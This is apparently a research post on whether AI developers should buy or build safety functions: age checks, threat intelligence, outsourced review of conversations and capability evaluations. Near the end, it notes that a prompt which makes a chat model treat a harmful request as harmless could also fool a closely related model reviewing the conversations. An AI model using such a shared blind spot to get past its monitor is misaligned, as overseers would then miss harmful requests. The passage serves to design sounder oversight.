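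Age checks give some idea of real volumes and prices. *Online Safety*, by the law firm RPC, reports that 32 online services completed 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025, after new British rules took effect. That is an annual rate of about 4.3 million checks per service on average, though the largest services probably did far more than the rest. At Stripe's list price, the average service would be above the break-even volume for building its own system, but at Didit's it would be well below it.

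The *Report on the use of age assurance* by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that services mostly paid towards the lower end of a range from £0.05 to £0.30 per check. Age checks can be much simpler than identity checks, so their prices aren't directly comparable. The age check closest to an identity check is matching a photo ID to the user's face, which also had a low median cost, although a few social media services reported costs slightly above £0.30.

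Cost rarely decided which methods the services used. They more often mentioned compliance, accuracy, privacy and user experience, although three considered cost when choosing between a vendor and their own system. The law can also affect whether a firm buys or builds. France requires platforms to use outside age verification providers, according to the National Law Review. By contrast, Coase noted that a sales tax encourages firms to do work internally because it applies only to what they buy.

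### How do the four categories compare?

The other reasons for buying or building are harder to put in a formula. The table applies the same eight tests to each category.

| | User verification | Threat intelligence | Process outsourcing | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | High fixed cost, which vendors spread over many clients | One undercover source can serve many clients | Low fixed cost, but small queues waste staff time | Few tests, each expensive to design |
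| Scarce expertise | Forged documents and deepfakes | Criminal forums and malware | Languages | Biology, hacking and deception |
| Speed | A vendor is ready now | Outside data can arrive weeks late | Firms can add staff quickly | Employees can test during training |
| Confidentiality | Passports and faces | Little has to leave the developer | Private conversations | Unreleased models |
| Measurability of quality | Good, with enough test attacks | Poor, because nobody knows what a feed missed | Good only for known cases | Poor, especially for negative results |
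| Internal knowledge lost by buying | Why users fail | Little, if investigators are employees | What new misuse looks like | How the model behaves and fails |
| Dependence on one supplier | Moderate | Low, as feeds add to each other | High for rare languages | High |
| Worth of an outside judgement | Low | Moderate, for attribution | Low, except in disputed cases | High |

**User verification** is the clearest case for buying. Verification systems are generic, the developer can test their quality, and few developers are likely to need enough checks to justify building their own. The main risk is losing the ability to judge what the vendor supplies. Ofcom was concerned that some services relied on their vendors' fairness tests without seeing which groups the test data covered. Just under two-thirds of services that estimate age from a face had set a buffer above the legal age, although this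 is one of the most important settings. Under Ofcom's September guidance, services should vet their age-check vendors regularly and remain ultimately responsible themselves, according to MLex's *Online services should regularly vet age-assurance vendors, UK watchdog says* (2026).

**Threat intelligence** involves two jobs, collecting data and investigating accounts. A developer should buy the data, because joining dozens of criminal forums for its own use alone would be very expensive, while a vendor can sell what it learns to many clients. The developer should employ the investigators itself, because their work depends on its own logs and on knowing what normal use of its model looks like, which makes that work a specific asset in Williamson's sense. Since data feeds barely overlap, the developer usually gains more by adding a different source than by looking for the single best one.

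The choice is less clear for **process outsourcing**. Outside firms offer language skills and spare capacity, but reviewers are the first people to see a new kind of misuse. If they all work for a vendor, the developer learns about it only when somebody escalates a case. A developer can outsource most of the volume and still have its own staff review a small random share of ordinary cases every week. It should also write the guideline and decide the test cases itself, because a vendor that controls both would be evaluating its own work.

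Capability evaluation gets a different answer, because part of what the developer buys is the fact that an outsider did the work.

### What is independence worth?

The economic theories above assume that a service is equally useful whoever supplies it. If so, a developer should probably do its own evaluations, because their quality is hard to specify in a contract, the model is secret, and employees know it best. An in-house team can also test every version during training, while outsiders may get only a few days of access before release. A rich developer can match an outside evaluator's skill by hiring the same biologists and hackers, but it can't give the public a reason to trust a favourable result from its own evaluation.

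Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, and an in-house team and an outside team would each find it in 90% of those models, with no false alarms. The outside team publishes everything it finds, but the developer withholds a third of the dangerous capabilities its own team finds.

| | In-house team | Outside team |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models found | 180 | 180 |
| Dangerous models reported | 120 | 180 |
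| Models publicly described as safe | 880 | 820 |
| Dangerous models among those | 80 (9.1%) | 20 (2.4%) |

The two teams are equally skilled, but a public all-clear from the in-house team is almost four times as likely to be wrong as one from the outside team. The outside team loses this advantage if it also softens its findings, perhaps because it hopes to be hired again.

In this example, the developer's own team and the outside team are equally informative to the developer when it decides whether to release a model, because it knows what its own team found. Independence mainly benefits customers, governments and others who see only the published result. A developer that considers only its own interests will therefore tend to buy too little outside evaluation. It may still want some, because a credible report helps it sell to cautious customers and because outsiders can notice what employees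 have stopped questioning.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that internal assessors can do some open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent of the team whose work they check. This is a good way to catch mistakes and is much easier to arrange than access for outsiders. But the assessors and the team still have the same employer, and readers depend on the company to publish the findings. A developer near a dangerous capability threshold therefore needs outside assessments as well as internal ones. The Forum is right that outside assessments shouldn't replace internal ones, since four days of outside testing can't replace months of work by people who know the model.

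### Mixed arrangements

Most developers will do best by combining these options. For verification, a developer can have a vendor run the checks and its own staff handle appeals. Stripe's *Before going live* warns customers that it may be unable to verify all their users, because some will decline a biometric check or have an unsupported document. It recommends offering those users another way to verify.

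Appeals can take a lot of staff time. If 3% of 1.5 million users are wrongly rejected and all of them appeal, the developer gets 45,000 cases a year. At ten minutes each, that is 7,500 hours, or the work of four to five full-time employees. A developer that would handle appeals itself under either arrangement can leave this cost out of the break-even calculation.

Appeals also create a security risk, as the Discord leak showed. Stripe advises customers to store only a reference to each verification and retrieve sensitive data when they need it. Appeals staff could then view an image on the vendor's system without the developer keeping a copy.

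A developer can also use two vendors for the same function. Ofcom found that services often offered several methods of checking age through more than one outside provider. A second vendor protects the developer if the first suffers an outage or a breach, and lets the developer compare the two vendors' results. If one vendor rejects 3% of a random group of users and the other rejects 9% of a similar group, the developer knows to investigate. The disadvantages are a smaller volume discount and another company holding users' passports.

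### What can developers share?

Sharing spreads a fixed cost over more users. If four developers build one verification system for the illustrative $2.4 million and split the cost equally, each pays $600,000. At a vendor price of $2.00, each then breaks even at 375,000 checks a year instead of 1.5 million. The developers would also have to agree on rules, security and who pays when something goes wrong. A vendor also spreads its fixed cost over many customers, but without competitors having to run a business together, so a joint system makes sense mainly if vendors charge far more than their costs.

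Sharing the result of a check looks more promising than sharing the system that runs it. Ofcom describes a pornography service whose users get a reusable token from an outside provider. The token proves their age to other sites in the provider's network without another check. If a million people each used three AI services, a reusable credential could cut the number of checks from three million to one million, and fewer companies would handle passports.

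Most services in Ofcom's study didn't use such credentials, partly because they weren't widely available when the rules took effect. Shared credentials would also spread mistakes, because an impostor who fooled one check could use the credential wherever it was accepted, much as one vendor's open internet connection affected four developers' tests. AI developers could reasonably accept a shared credential as proof of age and still run their own checks before giving someone access to dangerous cyber capabilities.

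Sharing threat intelligence gives developers information that no vendor sells, and it costs little compared with an undercover collection team.

Pooled funding would spread the cost of evaluation and protect evaluators' independence, but it is difficult to get developers to pay. Suppose a set of biology tests costs $5 million to develop and is worth $2 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $10 million, so the tests are worth developing. But no developer would pay the full cost alone, and each would prefer to let the other four pay if it could use the tests anyway. A compulsory levy would solve this. Allowing only contributors to use the tests would also solve it, but would exclude the companies that most need testing.

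The Frontier Model Forum calls for sustainable funding for assessment services. It warns that the field can't develop the depth and scale it needs without clear economic models and better coordination.

### Does a small developer need the same vendors?

A small developer has a stronger case for buying. At Stripe's list price, 20,000 identity checks a year cost $30,000, which wouldn't pay for one competent engineer.

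Review is similar. Suppose a developer gets 40 flagged conversations a day in Indonesian and each takes three minutes to review, which adds up to two hours of work. Having someone available around the clock would take 168 hours of cover a week, or more than four full-time employees, who would be busy about 8% of the time. An outsourcing firm can fill its reviewers' remaining hours with other clients' work. A developer that can wait until morning could use one part-time reviewer instead, so it should find out how urgent the cases are before paying for constant cover.

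Threat intelligence is harder for small developers to buy, because leading feeds cost at least $100,000 a year when researchers last asked buyers. A small company will probably get more from free hash lists, public reports and warnings from larger developers. Small companies also have less power to negotiate. A vendor may rewrite its breach clause for OpenAI but is unlikely to for a start-up that spends $30,000 a year, so the start-up is better off choosing a vendor whose standard terms it can accept.

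How much outside evaluation a developer needs depends more on how dangerous its model could be than on the size of the company. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that for models far from critical thresholds, it may be enough for outsiders to confirm selected parts of the developer's own testing. A company with 15 employees may need very little if it makes a weak customer-service model, but if it makes a powerful biology model, it needs serious outside testing that it may not be able to afford. Pooled funding would most benefit small companies with high-risk models.

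Even the smallest developer should employ someone who understands what the vendors do. Otherwise nobody at the company can tell whether the age buffer is set correctly or whether a cheap threat intelligence feed is full of false alarms.

### What changes as models take over review?

The cost of having people review conversations rises almost in proportion to the number of cases. A model has a higher fixed cost, because somebody must build it, test it and label new examples, but each extra decision costs very little. Automation therefore makes in-house review more attractive to large developers.

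Suppose an outsourcing firm charges $0.20 per decision, while an in-house model costs $950,000 a year to build and maintain, plus $0.01 per decision. The break-even volume is $950,000 ÷ $0.19, or 5 million decisions a year. If the model passes 10% of cases to human reviewers, and each of those costs $1.00 because it is difficult, the in-house cost per decision rises to $0.11 on top of the annual cost. The break-even volume is then about 10.6 million. At these prices, reducing the share of cases that need human review saves far more than making the model cheaper to run.

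AI developers are unusually well placed to automate the review of conversations themselves, because building models is their main business. But if a developer uses one model to talk to users and a closely related one to review the conversations, both may miss the same things. A prompt that causes the first to treat a harmful request as harmless could have the same effect on the second. Outside reviewers would then be worth paying for the smaller but more valuable job of labelling a random sample of cases without seeing the model's decision.

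Vendors can use AI models too. A firm paid for each decision could have its staff paste conversations into a cheap chatbot and approve whatever it answers. The firm would keep nearly all the saving, as in Hart and colleagues' economic model, and the developer would pay $0.20 for a decision it could have made itself for $0.01. The firm might also send users' private conversations to a model run by one of the developer's competitors. A review contract should therefore specify which tools the vendor may use and who keeps the savings.
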